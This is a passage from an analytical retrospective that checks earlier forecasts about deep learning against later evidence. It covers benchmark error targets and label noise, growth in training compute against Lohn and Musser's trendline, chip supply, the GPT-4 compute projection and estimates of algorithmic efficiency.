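Real classifiers already do some of this because they train on images that people labelled in the same way, so they learn the labellers' habits along with the objects. EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, was the strongest of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested. Their breakdown of its scores implies that, where the team had replaced an official label, EVA-02 gave the official label at least a third of the time and the corrected label about as often.

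Wrong labels therefore don't set a rigid lower limit on a benchmark's error rate. Some systems have official error rates of 8% or 9%, which is already lower than perfect recognition would get. But a system can learn only the labeling mistakes that follow a pattern, and it can match random ones only by luck or by having seen the test answers. The lowest achievable error rate is somewhere between zero and 12%, and very probably above 1%.

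For 28,685 of the images, the new annotators found a single label, and it agreed with the official one. On these images, EVA-02 had an error rate of 3.1%, and EfficientNet-L2, the network design behind the 2020-era system Noisy Student, had an error rate of 4.0%. By this measure, the 5% target had already been met when Thompson and colleagues set it. But images with one undisputed label are probably also easier to recognise, so it would be wrong to count this as a hit.

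The 12% figure is debatable. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and in an earlier case study of difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted the model's answer about half the time. The team also redefined some classes, so part of the disagreement reflects new definitions. Some redefinition was unavoidable, because *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) had identified classes that are near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", and classes that contain one another. Even with Northcutt's lower figure of 6%, a perfect classifier would narrowly miss the 5% target and fall far short of 1%.

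CoNLL 2003 has the same problem. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) relabelled the dataset using automatic consistency checks and changed 7.0% of the labels. On the original data, 47% of the answers counted as errors were correct. On the corrected data that share fell to 6%, and the best systems scored 97.1. If the 47% also holds for the record of 94.6, label mistakes account for about 2.5 points of its 5.4-point shortfall, which is already more than the 2% error rate the target allows. Correcting the labels removes most of this obstacle, but the best systems still miss the target, with an error rate of 2.9%.

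### Targets that people would miss

On SQuAD 1.1, people score 91.2 with partial credit and 82.3 when answers have to match exactly. They often miss an exact match because they select a slightly different stretch of the short Wikipedia passage, such as "in March 1876" instead of "1876", rather than because they misread it.

The best system of 2020 was 4.6 points short of a perfect score, compared with 8.8 for people. It had trained on about 88,000 questions and learned which stretch of text the annotators tend to choose. To reach the 2% target, a system's mismatch with the reference answers would have to be less than a quarter of people's, and to reach the 1% target, about a ninth. Under the exact matching that Thompson and colleagues adopted in 2022, even the 2% target requires a mismatch about a ninth of people's. Past some point, further improvement on this test has little to do with understanding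 the passage.

Translation is a clearer case. BLEU, the usual automatic score, counts how many words and short sequences of words a system's output shares with a human reference translation. It multiplies these counts together and penalizes output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Monday" and a system produces "The panel delayed the ballot to Monday". The two sentences mean the same thing but share no two consecutive words, so the system's sentence, scored on its own, gets zero. On the scale that Thompson and colleagues used, that is an error rate of 100%.

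When Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, they also scored a human translator, who got about 35 out of 100 against four reference translations and about 26 against two. The translations were of Chinese news stories, so the scores don't carry over directly to English–French, but they show that a good translation can get a low score. According to the supplement to the 2020 paper, a human translator may not reach a perfect score. The projections nevertheless include targets of 70 and 90, and a system could only score 90 by reproducing one particular translator's wording almost throughout.

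A subtler problem is that the projections calculate COCO's error rate by subtracting average precision from 100, which counts imprecise boxes as errors even when the detector has found and named the object correctly. COCO measures overlap by dividing the area shared by the detector's box and the official one by the total area they cover. It then applies ten thresholds, from 50% overlap to 95% in steps of five points, and averages the results. A detector that found every object, named it correctly and raised no false alarms, but whose boxes always overlapped the official ones by 82%, would pass seven of the ten thresholds and score 70. Its calculated error rate would be 30%, exactly the first target.

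The second target, a score of 90 (10% error), would require the same flawless detection with every box overlapping by at least 90%. If an object is 32 pixels wide and an otherwise perfect box is two pixels off to one side, the overlap is only 88%. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about the edge of a blurred or half-hidden object. The 30% target is demanding but may well be possible, while the 10% target probably isn't possible, at least with hand-drawn boxes as the answer key.

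An error floor also distorts estimates of the compute needed to reach a target. Suppose that 5 points of a benchmark's error can never be removed, and that the rest follows the theoretical fourth power, so that halving it takes 16 times the compute. Cutting the removable part from 10 points to 5 then lowers the total error from 15% to 10%. Someone who fits a power law to the totals will see a 1.5-fold improvement from 16 times the compute, and will conclude that compute grows as about the seventh power of the improvement. The fit will also give a finite amount of compute for reaching 4%, which no amount can achieve. This may partly explain why the 2020 exponents were around 50 for COCO, CoNLL and translation.

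### Cost, noise or neglect?

An unmet target proves little by itself, because systems would also have missed these targets if the targets were impossible or researchers had lost interest. But these explanations lead to different predictions about other evidence.

The cost explanation fits COCO worst. The 2022 revision estimated that reaching a 30% error rate would cost about $1 million and take about 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI had used three times that much compute on GPT-3 two years earlier. A large laboratory could have afforded the run many times over, yet Co-DETR was still four points short of that target in 2023. Either the revised curve was too optimistic or something other than training cost held detectors back.

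The skeptics' forecast is easier to defend on SQuAD. They could argue that the 2020 cost estimate of $10 million was too low and cite the revised estimate of $1 trillion, although most of that increase came from the stricter scoring. But if the remaining errors are mostly disagreements about where an answer begins and ends, a steep cost curve is to be expected, and more computing would bring very little useful improvement.

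Thompson and colleagues also wrote in the magazine that, faced with rising costs, researchers would have to find more efficient methods or "they will abandon working on these problems and progress will languish". They gave examples of cost already changing decisions. A large European supermarket chain had dropped a deep-learning system that was markedly better at predicting purchases, because its executives thought it too expensive to train and run. OpenAI had left a known mistake in GPT-3 because the cost made retraining infeasible.

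Researchers seem to have moved on from the text benchmarks. The CoNLL and translation records in the 2022 revision both date from the second half of 2020. In July 2026, MIT CSAIL's online tracker for the project, *The Computation Limits of Deep Learning*, still listed the 2022 revision's English–German leader first, though this is weak evidence because the tracker may be out of date.

But the timing doesn't suggest that cost drove them away. In 2018, two years before the forecast, SQuAD's creators released a harder version that included questions the passage doesn't answer. Systems were already matching or passing the human scores on the original. Researchers can learn little from a benchmark on which machines beat people, whatever the next point would cost. There was also money for large training runs elsewhere. GPT-3 took more compute in 2020 than CoCa did in 2022. The 2022 revision covered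 only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, which excluded generative models of language and audio, where much of the spending was going.

In image classification, by contrast, researchers never abandoned the benchmark. Volkov and colleagues describe ImageNet accuracy as still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition. But the best-funded developers no longer build their models around it. In Volkov and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 matched only 72.5% of the official labels and 77.6% of the corrected ones. These scores are far below those of specialised classifiers from 2020, but they are a very weak indication of how capable GPT-5.4 is.

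The forecast that systems would miss these targets was correct, but the reasoning behind it was often wrong. Wrong labels are enough to explain why systems missed the 1% target on ImageNet, and the scoring method is enough to explain why they missed the translation targets and the 10% target on COCO. On SQuAD and CoNLL, noisy answer keys and fading interest explain more of the failure than price does.

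The 5% error target on ImageNet is the hardest to judge. Classifiers still make mistakes that any person would notice, so there is room for real progress, but they might reach 5% partly by learning more of the labellers' habits. The revised forecast put the cost of reaching 5% at $1 billion. No developer is known to have spent close to that on an image classifier, so the forecast is untested. It would be refuted if a cheaper system reached 5%. A system that stalled at 7% would not confirm it, because wrong labels could also cause the stall.

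## Did growth in training compute slow when Lohn and Musser said it would?

Training compute did fall behind the trendline, as Lohn and Musser expected, but it had already done so before they published their report in January 2022. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. That is much faster than compute for the largest training runs grew between 2017 and 2020, but well short of the trendline, which rises more than elevenfold a year.

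### How the forecast worked

Lohn and Musser estimated training costs from rental prices. Google's TPU v3 was one of the cheapest AI processors to rent for the work it did. At its advertised top speed, it would take 57 hours to complete one petaFLOPS-day, at a cost of $450. On the trendline, the largest model of mid-2020 should have used about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost $9.4 million. By the end of 2021, the largest model should have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million.

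Lohn and Musser thought a government could pay that much, so they extended the trend and compared the projected costs with those of large public projects. At constant prices, a single training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, by October 2022. It would match the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and pass a year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion in today's terms, in October 2024. In June 2026 it would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States.

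Cheaper computing hardly changes the last date. Training compute on the trendline doubles about 3.5 times a year. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the cost of training still doubles about three times a year and passes US GDP in May 2027, eleven months later than at constant prices.

Most of the other estimates didn't need to be accurate, because the line is so steep that a tenfold error shifts a date by only about 11 months. The $450 price, for example, assumes that processors always run at full speed, but developers rarely get more than 30 to 50% of that. Real bills would be two or three times higher, which would make each date a few months earlier.

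From these bills, Lohn and Musser forecast that the trendline would break "within two to three years at the latest".

Lohn and Musser also argued that the world would run out of chips. About 123 million graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training, shipped in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia made 15% of them, a rate of about 75 million a year. It earned 37% of its revenue from data centres, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37% of its chips went there. After adding other manufacturers, they estimated a total of about 35 million AI chips a year. If each chip lasts three years, about 105 million are in service at once. By December 2025, a model on the trendline would take all of them three years to train.

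Lohn and Musser's remaining worry was the engineering needed to train one model on many processors. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. They run copies of the model on different parts of the data, put different layers of each copy on different servers, and split single layers among the chips in a server. The chips then have to keep sending one another their results, and with enough chips the connections between them become congested. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280. Lohn and Musser thought managing this communication was arguably the main obstacle to further growth. They cited experts who doubted that developers could spread transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, over many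 more processors than they were already using.

### When did the trendline break?

Lohn and Musser were inconsistent about whether the trendline still held. Early in the report they write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". But by their own figure GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and it came out nearly eight years later, so compute doubled every 4.8 months. Later they say that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trendline implied, and that a trillion-parameter model Nvidia had sketched, at 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, would have been a year behind the trendline if released in October 2021.

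A month after the CSET report, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems, several times as many as OpenAI had used. They split the recent systems into two groups. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. From late 2015, a few companies also trained much larger models, such as DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo, and compute for these had doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. Because the large group had only 16 models, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 7.7 to 17.1 months.

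By early 2022, the trend for large models had reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute trendline, which doubles every 3.4 months, was already at about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021, more than a hundred times higher. That gap equals almost two years of growth at the trendline's rate, so training compute had clearly fallen below the trendline by the time Lohn and Musser published.

Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI's trendline was steep because it combined two groups of models. It began in 2012 with ordinary systems and ended in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a flagship project from a very rich company. By their figures, doubling every 5.7 months for the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero multiplies compute by about 1,700, and the large models started at least 100 times above the ordinary ones. Together these give growth of at least 170,000-fold, close to the 300,000-fold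 that OpenAI reported. If this explanation is right, much of the steepness came from a single jump in what companies would spend on a flagship project, and extending the line meant assuming that the jump would keep repeating. Sevilla and colleagues preferred this explanation but weren't confident in it. A single trend that slowed after 2017 also fits their data.

AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master also make the break look sharper, because their unusually heavy use of compute makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Among record-setting models after 2015, they found that compute doubled about once a year with the two AlphaGo models included and every seven or eight months without them.

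Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend would not last, but their main reason, cost, doesn't explain when it ended. Staying on the trendline in mid-2020 would have cost about $9 million. Rough estimates that Sevilla and colleagues collected put GPT-3 at $4.6 million and AlphaGo Zero, three years earlier, at $35 million, so a company had already spent more on one project than the trendline required in 2020. The global chip shortage began in 2020, too late to explain the flat years before it. The difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors fits the timing better. Sevilla and colleagues list it among the possible causes, along with budget caps and the chance that companies had trained large models without announcing them.

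Cost does set an upper limit on growth in training compute, since keeping to the trendline would have become unaffordable by about 2024. But training compute fell below the trendline years earlier, when keeping to it was still cheap.

### Growth since the report

Epoch AI, the research institute that Sevilla directs, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times), which means it doubles roughly every five months. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a somewhat slower doubling time of about seven months for the largest models.

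The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares Grok 4 and some earlier models with the trendline. The range for GPT-4 comes from *Scaling AI*, Lohn's 2023 follow-up to the CSET report.

| Date | Compute trendline (FLOP) | Cost on the trendline at Lohn and Musser's price | Actual compute (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
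| May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $9 million | GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| End of 2021 | 9 × 10²⁵ | $450 million | Sevilla and colleagues' trend for large models: 8 × 10²³ | 110 times |
| March 2023 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | $9 billion | GPT-4: 1.4 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 40 to 120 times |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ | $2.6 trillion | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| End of 2025 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | $8 trillion | Grok 4, still the largest known | 3,000 times |

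Nobody knows the actual figures precisely, because the leading developers have mostly stopped publishing them. Some runs may be larger than any on record. In other cases Epoch AI has had to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, which overestimates the compute used by developers with unusually efficient methods. But neither problem could plausibly explain a 3,000-fold gap.

Training compute still grew quickly after 2020, despite the shortfall. The compute used in the largest training run grew by half between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, then about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, a period twice as long. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser wrote of an "impending slowdown". A reader who took this to mean that compute would grow more slowly than it had recently would have been badly wrong, because the slow period was already ending.

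Lohn and Musser expected growth to "slow rather than end abruptly" and progress to depend on "more modest increases in compute". They gave no rate, and even 1,600-fold growth is modest next to the trendline's 300,000-fold over the same five years. Their forecast of a break from the trend was therefore correct but fairly easy to meet. Almost any growth of more than elevenfold a year has to stop within a few years, and it would have been more useful to forecast how fast compute would grow afterwards.

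Their policy advice did depend on that rate. They suggested that if progress came to depend more on algorithms and hardware design, governments should concentrate on attracting and training researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". They also advised the planned US National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing and data, not to treat computing power as its main form of support. The slowdown they expected did not happen, so it does not support either recommendation, though there may be other good reasons for both.

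### Chips and clusters

Lohn and Musser's estimate of 35 million AI chips a year was almost certainly far too high, which made their case look weaker than it was. A data-centre chip costs much more than a gaming card, so a company that earns 37% of its revenue from data centres sends a much smaller share of its chips there, as Lohn and Musser acknowledge in a footnote. CNAS cites a report that Nvidia expected to ship 550,000 of its leading H100 chips in 2023. Even if each H100 counts as three of the older chips in Lohn and Musser's calculation, that is about a seventeenth of the 28 million a year they attributed to Nvidia. The comparison is loose because Nvidia also sold other data-centre chips, but it suggests that the trendline would have exhausted the supply in late 2024 instead of December 2025.

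Actual training runs have not come near the limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI also found that final training runs made up less than half of research and development compute spending at all three companies it could examine, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A record-setting run therefore uses a small part of the world's chips, while in Lohn and Musser's calculation a single run used all of them.

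The largest developers have increased their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of the chips, which can't go on forever. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top laboratories may hold so large a share that their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips. Lohn and Musser's supply limit could then start to constrain training compute, several years later than they predicted and at a much lower growth rate than they assumed.

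Lohn and Musser's worry about engineering has held up worst. By March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips, about 45 times as many as the system that trained Megatron-Turing NLG. The performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. More recently, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

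If each H100-equivalent does a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the New Carlisle site could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks. Even in a full year, it could do only about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 1/170 of the trendline's figure for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. This is better evidence that developers can use large numbers of chips for one model than the size of a data centre, whose owner may not be able to use every chip that way. Links between clusters are slower than links inside them, so training across clusters is a harder version of the traffic problem that the experts thought in 2021 might already be close to its limit.

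Developers also got around the problem by training for longer, which adds compute without adding chips. Epoch AI found that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, which has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. Growth in compute would then slow unless developers added chips faster.

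### The GPT-4 projection

Lohn and Musser also estimated the compute and money needed to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. They defined it as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. Training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by their calculation. That meant running 7,600 GPUs for a year, at a cost of about $200 million.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its compute or its size. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had cost $100 million, and Lohn worked backwards from there. The sum would rent between 24 and 69 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, depending on whether OpenAI paid the full price or the rate for a three-year contract. At 163 trillion operations a second, that comes to between 1.4 and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2022 projection is near the top of this range, so it was at worst about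 three times too high. (It may have been further out, because Altman's figure could include earlier experiments as well as the final run.)

The parameter count was much further off. Lohn's 2023 estimate was between 327 and 550 billion parameters, 30 to 50 times fewer than he and Musser had assumed. He thought the true design probably combined several models, each below that range.

The two results differ because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as on the size of the model. For a language model of this kind, training compute is roughly

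6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Put 17.5 trillion parameters and 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP into the same formula and the number of tokens comes out at about 370 billion. Lohn and Musser's GPT-4 was therefore 100 times larger than GPT-3 but would have read only about a quarter more text.

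They had taken this recipe from equations that OpenAI published in 2020, which implied that developers should use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Two months after the CSET report, DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. Its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat much larger ones because it had trained on far more text, and DeepMind concluded that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Under a common rule of thumb from this work, 20 tokens per parameter, 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is the right amount for a model with about 570 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, which is close to Lohn's later estimate.

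Lohn and Musser picked a model size that nobody built and used a scaling rule that developers soon abandoned, and the two errors cancelled. Under that rule, a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters needed about 124 times the compute, and OpenAI's actual increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was somewhere between 45 and 130 times. Had they applied DeepMind's rule to the same 17.5 trillion parameters, they would have projected nearly a thousand times more compute than they did, at a cost of about $190 billion. They deserve some credit for guessing the size of the increase, but the match is poor evidence that their method could predict how much compute a future model would need.

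OpenAI was also behind the projected trendline, which reached a training run of 450,000 petaFLOPS-days around September 2021, a year and a half before GPT-4 came out. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI was concentrating on adapting GPT-3 into products such as Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI did sell those products, but it was also preparing a run about as large as the one they had described.

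### The 2023 follow-up

In December 2023 Lohn argued that the slowdown had become visible. He took Epoch AI's data and kept the models that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the record at the time. A line with a kink fitted them far better than a straight line. By one standard statistical criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

The kink is good evidence that growth had slowed at some point, which agrees with Sevilla and colleagues, but it doesn't show that growth was still slowing in 2023. For that, Lohn relied on weaker evidence. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. OpenAI had also said in June 2023 that it wasn't training a GPT-5, which he found believable given the cost. He wrote that companies "appear to be more reluctant to increase their spending". In CSET's *Summary of Scaling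 AI*, a one-page version for policymakers, this became the statement that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

One of these signs was out of date before the follow-up appeared because, as CNAS notes, Altman said in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 880 days after GPT-4. If the gaps between versions had kept doubling, it would have come out in September 2028. But companies choose version numbers for marketing, so the gaps between them are not a good measure of compute. Grok 4 is a better test. It came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used 12 to 35 times as much compute as Lohn estimated for GPT-4, which implies a doubling every five and a half to eight months. This gives no sign that companies became less willing to do large training runs after 2023.

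Lohn also looked at downloads from Hugging Face, a popular repository of free models. In July 2023 its two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest models, and each had over 40 million downloads a month. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA got 25 times as many downloads as the 65-billion-parameter version. These figures show what people want to run on their own computers, but not much about demand for the most capable models, which their developers offered only as a paid service. Lohn acknowledged that this could bias the data.

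His economic argument for smaller models was stronger. Larger models cost more to run, and he estimated that running costs grow with the square root of training costs, so a model that costs 100 times more to train costs 10 times more to run. By his formula, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about 24 cents per thousand tokens produced, when OpenAI was charging 12 cents. Developers therefore had good reason to train a smaller model for longer, or to use a large model to teach a small one (distillation).

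He also thought that developing better methods was a better investment than building larger models. Extrapolating from OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems, he calculated that a model with a trillion-dollar training budget would solve just over 91% of them. Somebody had already solved 94.4% by adapting GPT-4.

That part of the follow-up looks better now than it did in 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. The figure includes the further training that follows a model's first pass through its text, according to a clarification relayed to the LessWrong forum in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Outsiders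 had expected more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one series of Claude models and lowered his estimate in response.

It is too early to say whether the largest runs have stopped growing. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but a few may have been bigger. Nesov guesses that the largest used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷, three times as much as Grok 4. He also notes that Anthropic has put off that run until January 2027, as one of several voluntary steps to pace the development of AI. If growth does slow for that reason, Lohn and Musser didn't consider it in 2022, when they asked only whether developers could sustain the growth.

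## How much more efficient did algorithms become?

Most estimates imply that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of two to six each year. The skeptics of 2020 to 2022 knew that algorithms were improving, and one of them had a good estimate of the rate, but they gave this progress little weight. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on where the gains came from, which researchers still dispute.

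### What the skeptics assumed

Thompson and colleagues measured the improvement in algorithms themselves but left it out of their cost projections, which is one reason the $100 billion figure was so high. In their 2022 ImageNet regression, three years of better methods improved results about as much as using ten times the compute, a gain of about 2.2 times a year. The 2020 regression implies nearly the same rate, 2.4 times a year. Few numbers in the paper changed so little between versions.

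Lohn and Musser used the 25-fold gain in the efficiency of matching AlexNet between 2012 and 2018, which is 1.7 times a year. Compute on the trendline grew more than elevenfold a year. They concluded that better hardware and algorithms were "unlikely to fully offset a slowdown" in the growth of compute, which leaves room for a partial offset. They also thought researchers would turn to more specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had made a major advance without record amounts of compute.

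Older evidence supported this caution. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. The survey found that over several decades, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace thought even this was optimistic, because people tend to study problems on which progress is fast. A forecaster who relied on the survey would have expected algorithms to contribute about as much as Moore's law, far too little to replace elevenfold growth in compute.

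### How to measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to take an old result and find how little compute newer methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 15 months. Moore's law would have given an elevenfold gain over the same seven years.

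Retraining needs few statistical assumptions, but it covers only the results that somebody takes the trouble to reproduce. The alternative is to collect many published models and fit an equation to their scores, dates and training compute. The usual equation treats better algorithms as if they were extra compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier grows at a constant yearly rate, and the researcher finds the rate that best fits the scores. The ImageNet regression by Thompson and colleagues is equivalent, since dividing its yearly effect by its compute effect gives the rate.

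Fitting an equation uses far more models, but newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute, so it's hard to tell which raised their scores. The equation also usually assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best researchers, the estimate will be off. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce one prominent estimate by about a factor of ten.

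Both methods count FLOP, and a saving in FLOP doesn't always save money. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) split the large calculations in an image-recognition network into smaller ones. The network needed far fewer operations but took longer to run, partly because the chip had to move more data in and out of memory. Removing a step that normalises the numbers passing through the network hardly changed the operation count but substantially reduced the running time.

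### The estimates

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted an equation to published ImageNet results and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy had halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which is well above the rate for AlexNet and close to what Thompson and colleagues had found.

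The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, so efficiency grew 2.8 times a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time runs from about 2 months (64 times a year) to 22 months (1.5 times a year). They also found that growth in compute contributed even more than algorithms to better performance over the period.

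Those language models were scored on how well they predicted text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) aimed to measure capability more broadly. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper combined many of them into one scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. After adding data on training compute, the paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, according to Epoch AI's summary.

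In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which also used retraining. Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a 44-fold improvement in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

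| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 version | ImageNet error rates | Fitted equation | 2.2 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | Fitted equation | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 2.8 times (1.5 to 64) |
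| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | Fitted equation | 6 times |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | Retraining | 1.9 times |

The two retraining estimates are the lowest in the table, but they also cover the least demanding results, so they don't show that the estimates from the fitted equations are too high.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by a researcher who had worked on some of these estimates, reviews the literature and finds error bars on the efficiency gain that run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The researcher's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess is higher than most published figures because the researcher tried to include post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The researcher concedes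 that the evidence is poor.

### Six years at three rates

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large ones. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train in 2020, which would have cost about $1.6 million at Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day. The table shows the compute needed for an equally good model six years later at three rates, with the price of computing held constant.

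| Rate of improvement | Total gain in six years | Petaflops-days needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times every three years | 100 times | 36 | $16,000 |
| 3 times a year | 729 times | 5 | $2,200 |
| 6 times a year | 46,656 times | 0.08 | $35 |

Even the slowest of these rates, which Thompson and colleagues had measured but left out, cuts the required compute by 99% by 2026. Leaving out algorithmic progress is therefore a serious flaw in any forecast that extends more than a few years ahead.

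The bottom row is hard to believe. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, $35 of compute would train a model with about 235 million parameters on 4.7 billion tokens. That is less than a seven-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, trained on about a sixtieth as much text. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own researcher's best guess of 10 times a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible.

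A more modest comparison does not assume that a rate estimated for one period held in another. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

The statistical uncertainty compounds too. Over six years, the halving times of 2 to 22 months that Ho and colleagues gave in 2024 imply a gain of anywhere from about 10 times to nearly 70 billion times. Even a tenfold gain would matter a great deal to a cost forecast, but the high end of the range is not useful for forecasting.

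### Cheaper copies and better models

By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the compute originally used to train it. But using less compute to match an old result doesn't necessarily help anyone achieve a new one, so this alone did not show that the best image classifier of 2019 had become more efficient by the same factor.

Catching up to a leading model sometimes takes much less compute than training it did. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger language model BERT with only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But a developer can only distil a model that someone has already trained.

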